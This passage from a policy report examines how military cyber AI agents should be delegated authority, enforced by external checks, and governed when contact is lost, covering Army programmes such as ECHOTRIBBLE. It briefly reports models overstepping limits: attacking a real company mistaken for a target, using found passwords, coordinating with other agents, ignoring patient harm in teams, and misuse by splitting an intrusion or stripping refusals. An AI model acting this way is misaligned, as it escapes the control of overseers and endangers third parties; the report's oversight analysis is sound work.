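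These statements are compatible because the passage on AI is about the future, so an official can't cite it as permission to release an agent today. Human monitoring also has the same weakness as command by negation. When the link drops, the system becomes completely autonomous, whether or not anyone decided that it should.

### The law of armed conflict

Nearly all states that have taken a position accept that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations in wartime. Many of that law's detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that binds about 175 states, including Russia, China and Britain. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined. Customary law, which contains many of the same rules, still binds all four.

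Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by this article, but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. The US Air Force also requires legal reviews of cyber capabilities.

Legal reviewers normally examine a finished product, but an agent built on a language model may write a new program during an operation. If the agent uses that program to cause damage, it may have used a weapon that nobody reviewed. Reviewers can partly address this by examining the agent together with its limits, including safeguards that do not rely on the model to follow them. An updated model may need a new review, so the rule on substantial changes in Directive 3000.09 would be worth adopting.

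Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. It also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty to cancel or suspend part of customary law, and the Pentagon's law of war manual includes it among its precautions.

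Many cyber operations are not attacks in this sense. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, counts as an attack any operation reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. States disagree about operations that only stop a computer from working. France counts them as attacks, while Israel requires physical damage. Isolating a server on one's own network is not an attack under either view, but disabling a foreign server might be.

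The duty to cancel is the hardest legal problem for an agent out of contact. It depends on something becoming apparent, but the treaty doesn't specify to whom. For example, headquarters might learn that the foreign server now holds a clinic's records but be unable to tell the agent, which could otherwise stop. Or the agent might open files that any officer would recognise as medical and carry on because its instructions don't mention them.

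The law permits weapons that nobody can recall, such as an artillery shell in flight. But a shell lands within a minute or two, and the facts about its target rarely change in that time. The same justification doesn't apply to an agent that has been out of contact for three days. An official who expects the link to fail must limit in advance how long the agent may rely on its last confirmed information, and must require it to check the target again before any irreversible step. If testing shows that the agent can't do this check reliably, it shouldn't have authority to attack while out of contact.

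### What other states have accepted

The United States has endorsed a broader principle abroad than it applies in Directive 3000.09. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. The declaration covers military AI in general, with no exception for cyber. Endorsing states commit to having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and to having safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding, and neither China nor Russia was among the endorsers.

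Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". People can be involved by setting an agent's limits before it starts, so this position would not rule out an agent that keeps working during an interruption.

In the same year, China proposed banning a narrow class of autonomous weapons that meet several criteria at once, including being lethal and being impossible to terminate once started. Most cyber agents would fall outside the ban because they are not lethal, although an agent cut off from its operators and without a local stop control would meet the termination criterion.

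### What the US Army does now

Army Cyber Command uses a governance board to decide which tasks its agents may do unsupervised. The agents come from Task Force Lexington, a team of eight to ten people that the command set up in April 2026. Each agent has a work role that a human would otherwise fill, such as host analyst. DefenseScoop reports that the team took about 45 days to build and train agents that mimicked human workflows. The command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost, so it should be less vulnerable to a supplier switching off a model.

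In August, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that staff ask every day whether a risk is for a human or an agent. In October, Ceder reported in Military Times that the board decides whether an agent may continue a task without human intervention. Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop. He also told the same conference that every machine team checks in with its human team daily and that people check the agents' work (MeriTalk, 2026).

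"Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves an action before it happens, and a daily check-in is much looser. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that pace, someone who checks once a day has to review about three months of human work each time. The command may well check risky actions more often, but it hasn't said so publicly.

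Eubank wants to loosen the agents' guardrails in steps. In The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, he describes treating each agent like a new human operator who is "only allowed to do so much". The agents trained in a sandbox before working on the Army's part of the military network, and he said none had yet strayed. This resembles how General Dempsey wanted commanders to build trust in their officers, and it is a sensible way to begin. But the agents earned their record under supervision, and good behaviour under daily checks does not show what an agent will do when nobody can check it.

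The Army's next step is Project Griffin, a pilot for agents that detect intruders and act against them. It drew 108 submissions in a week. In October the Army picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, for a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The Army had asked for an automated audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function to govern actions such as changing firewall settings and patching software, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*.

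At a conference covered by MeriTalk, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described the aim as an autonomous response "within prescribed parameters of a human operator", which this report calls bounded delegation. Pugh also said that the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. Before letting an agent act on these detections, the board would also need to know the platform's false-alarm rate, because each false alarm could lead the agent to cut off a healthy machine.

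The Army is still working out which responses to allow. "Are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" Eubank asked, as quoted in The Vanguard USA. The Army has published no rule for what these agents should do if they lose contact. Monitoring may also be uncertain elsewhere in the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of ten officials on other AI projects told congressional auditors they didn't know whether monitoring would continue after deployment.

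### Whether cyber agents need their own rule

One can reasonably argue that existing command responsibility is enough. A commander who orders a cyber operation answers for it, whatever tools the unit uses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that traditional rules of engagement constrain the use of AI even where Directive 3000.09 does not. Response actions already need a specific order and sometimes notice to Congress. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also call for the ability to deactivate any system that shows unintended behaviour. Another layer of approval would add delay when attacks can take seconds. Pugh warned in October against letting "potential fears" keep the Army from fully embracing the technology.

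Holding a colonel accountable for an agent's actions settles who takes the blame, but it helps much less with earlier decisions, such as whether the agent should isolate the scheduling server at three in the morning, or which reviews the colonel should require before leaving the agent unsupervised.

A person can also approve an action without having real control over it. Military Times reports that the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the time or information to challenge the system. An officer who approves an agent's actions days in advance knows even less about each one.

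Others want the rules to reach further. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the National Defense University, calls the directive good and necessary but insufficient in scope and depth for current AI. Tan would keep the existing definitions but fix them, partly because it is unclear where agents that plan and carry out several steps belong. These proposals are largely about software that helps people decide what to attack, but the case for a rule is at least as strong when the software carries out the operation itself.

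Congress may set rules for human control of military AI. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and military AI, intervene in their operation and take manual control (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The military would keep records of how these systems chose targets, and the bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository would be especially useful for cyber agents, whose mistakes might otherwise stay secret.

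The effect of a final law will depend largely on how it defines the systems it covers. A right to intervene is also of little use to an operator who has no link to the agent, unless the law requires a fallback.

Cyber agents need their own rule, but deleting the cyber exclusion from Directive 3000.09 would be a clumsy way to provide it. Many agents might then qualify for the exemption for non-lethal force against equipment and still skip senior review. Others would need approval from three very senior officials before development and again before use, which is excessive for an agent that changes firewall settings.

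A short cyber rule could leave routine approvals to bodies like the Army's board, name the official who must approve anything beyond the military's own network, and require a new review when the model changes. It should also restore the plain sentence about lost communications that the department dropped in 2023. Without waiting for the rule, the board could record, for each task it releases from supervision, what happens to the permission if the agent misses a daily check-in.

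## Setting the limits of the delegation

An official with the authority to release an agent still has to write down what the agent may do. The base commander might first write that the agent may isolate any server, except those that run the clinic and the control tower, for up to six hours. This rule doesn't mention laptops or user accounts. Under this rule, the agent could also isolate a server for six hours, reconnect it for a minute and isolate it again, or isolate every permitted server on the same night.

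A delegation should be clear enough that a stranger with a reliable log could tell whether the agent was allowed to take each action. Yazdinejad and colleagues set a similar standard for the "autonomy envelope", their term for what a defensive system may do without human approval. The envelope must cover every class of action, include limits of place, time and function, and let an auditor trace each action to an authorised policy.

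### What a delegation has to state

The purpose states the result the commander wants, and an enemy can exploit one that is loosely worded. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to reduce the number of alerts, which may suppress noisy signals that matter. Another agent, told to contain suspicious computers, may settle on a few signs of suspicion that an intruder can then avoid showing. A better purpose for the base's agent would be to keep flights, fuel, the clinic and the control tower working, and to slow an intruder until a person can take over. The agent would then have a reason to choose the countermeasure that disrupts those services least.

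The delegation should list the permitted systems and identify each by something hard to confuse, such as a certificate issued to it by the base's administrators. Names aren't enough. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. Everything not on the list should be out of bounds. Forgetting to list a new laptop then leaves one laptop undefended, whereas if the commander lists only forbidden systems and forgets a hospital, the agent may attack it.

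Permitted and forbidden effects need their own entries because the same action can have very different effects. Suspending a user account is usually a nuisance, but if the account belongs to the only administrator on duty, nobody may be able to log in and correct the agent. Yazdinejad and colleagues would forbid automatic changes to safety-critical controls "except under emergency authority", but they don't specify who declares the emergency. If the agent can declare it, the prohibition does little to restrict the agent.

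A time limit has to cover each effect as well as the delegation itself. Otherwise an agent whose authority ended at noon may leave a server isolated all week. Approvals should also expire, because one sent over a degraded link may arrive an hour late, when the server is doing something else. An authority lease adds a shorter deadline that a person must keep renewing.

The agent should also get only the credentials and computing power the job requires. S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own* reports that the multinational guidance of May 2026 recommends issuing credentials just in time for a task. The delegation should forbid the agent to use any password it finds. Mythos 5 used one to enter a security company's database. Tight limits also reduce what an intruder gains by taking over the agent. DefenseScoop reports that an official who wants companies to build a threat-detection system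 called IRON worried about this, saying that vulnerable agents roaming a network would only give adversaries more to attack.

The delegation should cap the number of copies of the agent and list the machines they may run on, because a stop order has to reach every copy. If the agent may hand tasks to helpers, their actions should count towards its limits. Otherwise, three helpers that may each isolate five laptops can isolate 15 in total. Dykstra wants every chain of delegation to lead back to a human, with a record of what each agent authorised and under what conditions.

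Agents may also work together without anyone planning it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. A delegation should therefore state that no message from another agent can widen the authority it grants.

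Third parties, such as contractors and allied units on the base's network, need a warning if the agent's actions may affect them. Yazdinejad and colleagues would have operators agree on the channels beforehand and measure how quickly the warnings arrive. If the agent can't send a warning because the link is down, it shouldn't take the action that requires one.

Finally, the delegation has to state when the agent must return to a human. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a rule with four triggers: too much time has passed, the system's confidence is too low, the risk is too high, or the effect on outsiders is too large. Any one of these should make the system either request authorisation or switch to a mode with less authority. An agent that has lost contact cannot request authorisation, so it can only switch to the mode with less authority. In Hepworth and colleagues' rescue story, by contrast,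 the vehicle relaxed its own limit when nobody answered.

The confidence and risk estimates in this rule may come from the agent, which may be biased towards continuing, as Mythos 5 was. So a delegation should also include triggers that don't depend on the agent's estimates, such as the agent isolating a set number of machines or a signature check failing.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and consequence

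Dykstra would let a cyber-defence agent contain a threat temporarily but require an operator to confirm any lasting policy change. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli instead bases the agent's authority on what the action affects, so the same step may need approval on one system but not on another. A commander needs both tests, because an action that is easy to reverse can still do harm, such as isolating the scheduling server, and a permanent one may hardly matter, such as deleting a spare copy of an installation file.

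Whether people can reverse an action also depends on where they are. If the agent isolates the computer that runs the satellite modem, someone on the base can reconnect it in a minute, but headquarters can't reconnect it at all. Planners should classify an action as reversible only after the people who would be present have practised reversing it.

A simple rule for a standing delegation is to let the agent act alone if people can undo the action completely and soon, and nobody is likely to suffer in the meantime. The agent needs approval if only one of these conditions holds, and must not act if neither does. This rule is too strict for the spare installation file, but that does little harm because the agent can usually quarantine a file instead.

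The people in charge should do this sorting in advance. Dykstra insists that the agent works within the policy and does not write it. Dykstra also wants the agent's permissions to shrink when it has less evidence, so an agent that had lost half its sensors might keep the power to isolate laptops but not servers. An enemy could exploit this by blinding the sensors, but a rule that lets an enemy reduce the agent's powers is safer than one that lets an enemy expand them.

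Neither Dykstra nor Yazdinejad and colleagues settle who should approve an attack on a foreign network, since their cyber agents are defensive. A stricter proposal for highly autonomous agents would require executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations. This is sensible and fits the American system, in which the power to order such operations starts with the president. But the order also needs a complete set of limits, because senior approval doesn't make up for missing ones. If the order doesn't limit the number of copies of the agent, for example, a president who signs it has approved an unlimited number.

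### Harm from a series of permitted steps

Suppose the agent suspects that an intruder has reached the base's backup server, so it isolates the server. An hour later it isolates the server that checks passwords, then suspends the accounts of two technicians whose logins look odd. Each step is reversible and has a decent justification, but together they leave the base's staff unable to restore data or log in to fix the problem.

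Oktenli argues that a control that checks actions one at a time can't detect this kind of harm, because the harm comes from the sequence of actions. Attackers can exploit the same gap, as spies did in 2025 when they split an intrusion into pieces that Claude would accept.

A person can't realistically approve every step. Oktenli expects agents in battle to make hundreds of small decisions a minute, and at 300 a minute a reviewer would have a fifth of a second for each. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, add that approving every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Reviewing overall patterns isn't enough either, because some harms become visible only after they have happened. The paper concludes that people must do more of their oversight beforehand, by setting the rules and the conditions for calling a human, and should revise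 both after each operation.

Some of those rules can apply to totals. The delegation might let the agent isolate two servers at a time, each for no more than six hours in any 24, so that reconnecting a server for a minute does not restart the limit. The delegation can also rule out certain outcomes. Before each step, a program can check what the network would look like afterwards and block the step if, for example, no administrator would be able to log in.

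The drawback of totals is that an intruder can use them up. If the agent may isolate five laptops, the intruder can draw attention to five unimportant ones and then work from a sixth. The agent should report when it nears a limit, and the commander should base the limit on how many machines the base can do without. Outcome rules are harder to exploit this way, but they require an accurate list of which services depend on which machines, and many organisations don't have one.

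### Enforcing limits outside the model

A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows them, and Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within a few turns. An enemy may also be able to persuade the model to ignore a limit. Oktenli proposes that a separate mechanism at the point of action decide what is permitted, preferably one anchored in hardware that the AI doesn't control.

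On the base, this could be a small program on a separate machine. The agent would send it requests, such as "isolate laptop 14 for two hours". The program would hold the necessary credentials, check each request against the delegation and the running totals, and carry it out or refuse it. The agent would have no password for the network equipment, so someone who persuaded the agent to exceed the delegation would still have to get past the program. The program would accept only requests in a fixed format, so the agent could not send it arguments.

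The agent should not be able to change this program or the log of its own actions. Dykstra applies the same rule to any independent check on the agent, and warns that a second model with the same instructions, tools and data adds little independence. An ordinary program with a short list of rules is easier to test than a second model, though someone still has to protect the machine it runs on from the intruder.

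The commander should still explain the limits to the agent, since a firm note was enough to stop Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns. An agent that doesn't know its limits will also waste time on requests the program rejects, and may look for another way to do the same thing.

Explanation matters most for limits that a simple program can't check. The program can confirm that laptop 14 is on the list and that the agent has isolated only three others, but not whether the intruder forged the log entry that made laptop 14 look compromised, or whether isolating it serves the commander's purpose. External enforcement limits the damage from a bad decision, but the agent can still make many bad decisions within those limits.

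### Responsibility within a team of agents

An agent that delegates to helpers can create a gap in responsibility even if each helper behaves well on its own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. Each team had eight coders and a manager that split the job into eight parts.

In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and money. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and one to five points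 for the two least capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team were less likely to test the whole program on real data. When they noticed harm to patients, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. About 84% of the gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

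When the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed to change any file, the share of cases caught rose by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, averaged across five models. A written safety specification raised the share by about 15 points. Using both raised it by about 32 points, which was more than the advantage of working alone. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap between the team and a coder working alone, and neither did having the coders review each other's work.

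The lead alone was less reliable with two of the models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference in that task. A commander therefore can't use tests of one agent, or even of a team on another job, to predict how a team will behave.

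These experiments used only Claude models and had no intruder or broken link, so they can't show how large the effect would be in a cyber operation. Naming a lead is still an easy precaution. The base's delegation could make one helper responsible for checking how the team's combined actions affect flights, fuel and the clinic. The lead in the study could change anything, which is too much power for an agent on a military network. The base's lead would be safer if it could pause the other helpers and undo their temporary actions, but not approve new ones. A person should write the safety specification, which the managing agent wrote in the study.

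### A delegation for the remote base

The base commander signs this version, which is valid for 30 days. Its purpose is to keep flights, fuel, the clinic and the control tower working, and to slow an intruder until a person takes over. Approval means a signed message from the duty officer at headquarters. Each message covers one action and expires after 15 minutes. The separate program refuses any request that the table doesn't cover.

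| Subject | The agent may do alone | The agent needs approval to | The agent may never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops and workstations | Isolate up to five at a time, until a person checks them | Isolate more than five | Erase one |
| Servers | Isolate up to two at a time, each for at most six hours in any 24 | Isolate the scheduling server, or exceed either limit | Isolate the clinic's or control tower's servers |
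| Network traffic | Block traffic between two of the base's computers for up to six hours in any 24 | Block it for longer | Block the satellite link, the stop control, the clinic or the control tower |
| User accounts | Suspend an ordinary account for up to six hours in any 24 | Suspend an administrator's account | Create an account or change its privileges |
| Files and logs | Copy logs and quarantine suspicious files | Delete a file, or restore a server from a backup | Alter logs or backups, or open medical records |
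| Outside organisations | Send a standard warning to listed contacts | Share evidence with them | Enter or act on their systems |
| Copies and helpers | Run up to three helpers on its own server, within these same totals | Move to the standby server | Run anywhere else |
| Credentials and computing | Use what the base has issued to it | Use more of the base's computing power | Use credentials it finds, or get computing power elsewhere |
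| Its own controls | Report a fault | Nothing | Change its limits, its model or the program that enforces them |

Even with approval, the agent also may not take any step that would leave the base without a working administrator account. It must return to a human when it reaches any of its totals, when a signature check fails, when it loses its sensor data, or when an intruder approaches a server that it may not isolate alone. Only a new delegation signed by the commander can change an entry in the last column.

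On the night of the intrusion, the agent could isolate the maintenance laptop immediately and block traffic from any other suspicious computer to the scheduling server. This might stop the intruder with only one laptop isolated, and the agent would not need to ask about the server. But an intruder who had already stolen passwords could come back from another machine. The agent would then need approval to isolate the server, which it could not get while the link was down. The table limits the harm the agent can do while it waits, but the commander still has to decide what it should do if no answer comes.

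The numbers are illustrative. A larger base could tolerate losing more laptops, and the scheduling server matters more on a night when a medical flight is due. The commander should be able to tighten an entry in minutes, but loosening one should require another signature and some thought.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE is a US Army Cyber Command programme for agents that would find and neutralise targets in enemy networks. The Intercept reported on the programme's documents for prospective contractors in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, the project's web page says the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". A question-and-answer document for contractors describes the agent's missions as mainly offensive.

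Under the reported requirements, operators can set initial triggers that determine what the agent attacks and where, and the agent is supposed to destroy itself when it has finished. The documents define neutralising a target to include disabling it temporarily, disabling it permanently and deleting it. A careful delegation would separate these, since the target's owner can recover much more easily from temporary disabling than from the other two.

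The programme's plans for copying are less clearly limited. In a scenario presented to vendors in June, an agent on a laptop finds other devices on the network and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The published accounts mention no maximum number of copies, no way to recall an agent, no time limit for one that never finds its target, and no duty towards the owners of networks it crosses. Even Stuxnet, whose makers also expected it to work out of contact, had an expiry date and a limit on how far each copy could spread.

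Critics have concentrated on the agent's route and judgement. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" asked Hyrum Anderson, head of the AI security company Abundant, in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. He gave the example of an agent that passes through an American water utility because the enemy is operating from there, and disables the utility too. Triggers that identify the target perfectly wouldn't prevent this. The delegation would also need to list the networks the agent may pass through, or at least the effects it must never cause along the way.

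William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, said public AI lacks the understanding of the world that lets a 19-year-old Marine corporal recognise when not to shoot. Current models have far more knowledge than any corporal, so the doubt is whether they will use it to hold back. The incidents of 2026 suggest that they don't do so reliably. Geekweek's *USA chce AI do cyberataków na wrogów* reports that David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, called it extremely dangerous to build autonomous systems for neutralising threats, given the known limitations of current methods.

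The requirement for secrecy makes the agent hard to check afterwards. It should report to the Army as little as possible, hide any transmissions it has to make, and delete itself, ideally before the victim notices. The military reason for this is obvious, but a commander may then have no record of what the agent did on the way. By contrast, DefenseScoop reported that the solicitation for IRON, the threat-detection system, requires a complete, automated audit trail of every action. If an offensive agent can't keep such a record safely, the commander should give it fewer powers.

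Documents for vendors describe what a tool must be able to do, so they are not evidence that the Army plans to release ECHOTRIBBLE without further limits. Tom's Hardware reports that Army Cyber Command and its innovation centre will set the rules of engagement. The command says it keeps a human in the loop for all its present agents' work (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026), but ECHOTRIBBLE is still a prototype programme, so that statement may not cover it.

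The Army didn't answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage, and it isn't publicly known whether a working tool exists. Evaluators narrowed 65 proposals to five in early October. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* reports that they had chosen one by 8 October, but Tom's Hardware describes the selection as still to come. Before any contract leads to a deployed agent, the Army should at least set a maximum number of copies, an end date and a rule for civilian networks. These limits are much easier to build in at the start than to add to a finished tool.

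### Situations nobody foresaw

A serious objection to specifying the delegation in such detail is that no one can list in advance everything that might happen in a war. Armies adopted mission command because orders that specified everything tended to fail once fighting began. If its table forbids isolating the clinic's server, an agent that follows the table exactly might leave the server connected while an intruder alters patients' records, although any sensible officer would disconnect it.

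Baum and colleagues explain why the officer's freedom is hard to transfer to an AI agent. A manager who delegates to a person relies on years of training and shared habits, and can ask whether the person sees why something matters. None of this works reliably with an agent. Their example is a self-driving car that responds correctly to every reason to brake or merge but ignores its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. The agent's instructions therefore have to include the broader aims that a human colleague would absorb at work, along with the rules.

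When the list doesn't cover a situation, the agent can therefore use the purpose as a guide, but only to choose among actions it already has permission to take. In the clinic case, it could isolate the laptop the intruder is using, suspend the stolen account and alert anyone it can reach. If it could also give itself new powers whenever the purpose seemed to require them, an enemy could get around the table's limits by faking an emergency. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a purpose, and they exceeded their limits to solve the exercises they had been given.

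Because the limits are strict, an agent will sometimes hold back while something terrible happens that it could have prevented. Commanders can reduce that risk by running exercises in which unexpected things go wrong and revising the table afterwards, though each new exception makes the table harder to check. Even Yazdinejad and colleagues' short framework lists deceiving the intruder both as something a system may do automatically and as a reason to call a human. For cases like the clinic, it would be better to have a person on the base with the authority and training to disconnect the server.

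Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets the limits has to answer for what follows, even if they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. A commander who forbids the agent to touch the clinic's server would have to answer to the patients if an intruder used the server to harm them, as would a commander who allows it if a forged alert led the agent to disconnect the server during surgery.

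## Deciding what the agent does when contact is lost

When the base's agent asks for approval and nobody answers, it follows its default on lost contact, which is the behaviour people set in advance for when an agent can no longer reach its operators.

### Six possible defaults

The simplest default is for the agent to stop at once. Testers can check this easily, and headquarters knows when the agent stopped acting. Stopping suits offence better than defence, because an attacker can often try again later, while a defender who stops leaves the intruder free to carry on. A sudden stop can also do damage. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) calls it vital that shutting down a robot doesn't accidentally harm the crew or vehicle. Similarly, an agent that has removed a firewall's old rules shouldn't stop before loading the new ones.

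Letting the agent finish its current step avoids this problem, provided someone has defined what counts as a step. Loading the new firewall rules is a suitable step because it takes seconds and leaves the firewall working, whereas "clean the server" is too broad and might take all night. In offence, the current step might be the attack itself, so letting the agent finish it would defeat the purpose of stopping. Planners would have to divide the operation into short steps and mark the ones the agent should abandon if contact is lost.

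An agent told to hold and observe leaves its existing measures in place, starts nothing new and keeps recording. On the base, this would give investigators a good account of what the intruder did, but it would not stop the intruder. In a foreign network, holding preserves the agent's access until the link returns, but the network's owner may find the agent while it waits, so a hold needs a time limit.

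Continuing with reversible actions only is the most useful default in defence, because much of what a defender does to contain an intruder, such as isolating computers and blocking traffic, is temporary. The default is much less useful in offence. An agent might disable a foreign system for an hour, but the system may not come back undamaged, and the agent's own side can't send anyone to repair it.

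Continuing the whole mission makes sense when people would die if the agent stopped. If malware takes over the steering of a moving supply truck, an agent on board should remove it without waiting for headquarters. Or suppose that, in an offensive operation, a commander orders an agent to disable an enemy radar at 02:00 so that rescue helicopters can pass. If the link fails at 01:50 and the agent stops, the helicopters fly past a working radar. But if headquarters cancels the flight at 01:55, an agent that continues will disable the radar for nothing, and the enemy may think an attack has begun.

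Finally, the agent can withdraw by undoing what changes it can, giving up its access and leaving. On its own side's network this usually means abandoning the defence, so it makes sense mainly when the agent may itself be compromised. Kott would let a defensive agent destroy itself in exceptional cases, when no other safe option remains. Withdrawal is more attractive in a foreign network, but an agent that deletes itself may also delete the only record of what it did.

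### The case for stopping and the case for continuing

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that agents should fail toward inaction because they act faster than their supervisors can respond. If an agent may proceed whenever nobody objects, it will eventually do something irreversible that nobody approved, and an enemy can plan around the supervision. Oktenli would have the agent wait for a limited time before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation doesn't arrive. This safeguard doesn't depend on how quickly the agent or its supervisors act, and it works the same way when the link is down.

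Oktenli thinks that slowing every action to human speed would concede the advantage to the enemy, so an agent could still collect sensor data or reposition itself on its own. It would pass a decision to a person if it had less reason to trust its inputs, or if the proposed action didn't match its own assessment. A mistaken delay is often easier to repair than a mistaken attack, because headquarters can still order a delayed attack the next day but can't undo one that hit a hospital.

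This reasoning is weaker in defence, because the intruder keeps working while the agent waits. Yazdinejad and colleagues use the term "governance latency gap" for situations where a system can stay safe only by acting faster than people can authorise. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, object that asking for approval at the moment of a strike is far too late for the human to be in control. That is a good reason for people to make more of the decisions beforehand, but not for letting the agent proceed without them.

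In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, published by War on the Rocks, Nichols (2026) argues that agents should keep working when contact is lost. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, says the need to act when cut off has been constant throughout his career in cyber and special operations. An enemy can cut or corrupt the link to any distant data centre or headquarters, so a force whose agents depend on that link gives the enemy a way to switch them off. Nichols would run agents on models that the unit controls and have them carry out the commander's intent, as subordinates do under mission command. He argues that commanders who trust their agents in isolation can accept more risk, and that the agents can find more ways to complete the mission.

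He proposes that commanders qualify agents on real mission tasks, watch how they perform when cut off, and write abort criteria and escalation thresholds into their plans. He would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and "hold the line before kinetic force".

His evidence is limited, though. Since 2023 he has run agents at home that search for underpriced computer hardware and keep working when they can't reach him. He now runs dozens of them. He admits that he loses only his own money when they fail, and there is no sign that anyone is trying to jam them.

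Some of what Nichols reports supports the other side. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved, so a commander would struggle to predict which small tasks an isolated agent will fail. Nichols also warns that agents running on the same model can all fail together. He removes his models' built-in refusals when they get in the way of a mission, and tests the models again afterwards. But in the Hugging Face incident, some agents refused to join the others, and a force that removes refusals may lose that restraint when nobody is supervising the agents.

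Oktenli and Nichols would probably both let a cut-off agent isolate a laptop. They disagree about destructive actions that might protect someone, such as disabling the radar before the helicopters arrive. For now, Oktenli's rule is better for such actions, because agents in the 2026 tests misjudged which systems were real even with working links. A commander who adopts it has to plan another rescue route or another way to deal with the radar in case the agent aborts.

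### What the NATO design requires

The NATO group's design for a defensive agent is closer to Nichols's position. Kott and colleagues require the agent to work effectively without outside support when communications are limited or absent. It may delete or quarantine software and data on its own, provided it follows the rules of engagement and weighs the risks and benefits. The rules would permit such destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides. People must be able to observe, direct and modify the agent "when a need arises and circumstances permit".

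In one of the group's examples, an agent notices a suspicious application and asks its command node whether to delete it. If an authenticated reply arrives, the agent checks that it can carry out the order, tells the node whether it will, and reports the result. If no reply arrives, the agent decides for itself, so losing contact gives it more authority, as it did for the rescue vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story.

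Kott and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may break a friendly computer or delete important data. They would weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. This argument is persuasive for their main case, a single vehicle, ship or aircraft in battle with nobody aboard who has the skill or time to defend its computers. It is less persuasive for a base at night, where somebody could wake an administrator.

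The group's account of the agent Blue-17 also conflicts with its own rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on its own computer. Blue-17 wasn't confident that it had found malware, so it cautiously began by diverting the suspect program into a honeypot, a decoy system where it could watch what the program did. But it then overwrote the agent on a neighbouring device. The story is only an illustration, but it shows how easily an exception can arise when an agent is alone and its neighbour looks compromised.

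Kott and colleagues also describe a more cautious version, in which an agent with low or moderate confidence waits for a human analyst. They don't specify how long it should wait if the link is down, and they leave the agent's fail-safe process, including what should trigger it, to further research. Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, reported that daily military use was at least 10 to 15 years away, which seemed to leave time to answer these questions. Within seven years, the US Army had agents searching its networks, though under daily human supervision.

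### How an enemy could exploit the default

If an agent always stops when it loses contact, an enemy can disable it by jamming its link. Théron and Kott expected enemies to combine cyber attacks with electromagnetic ones.

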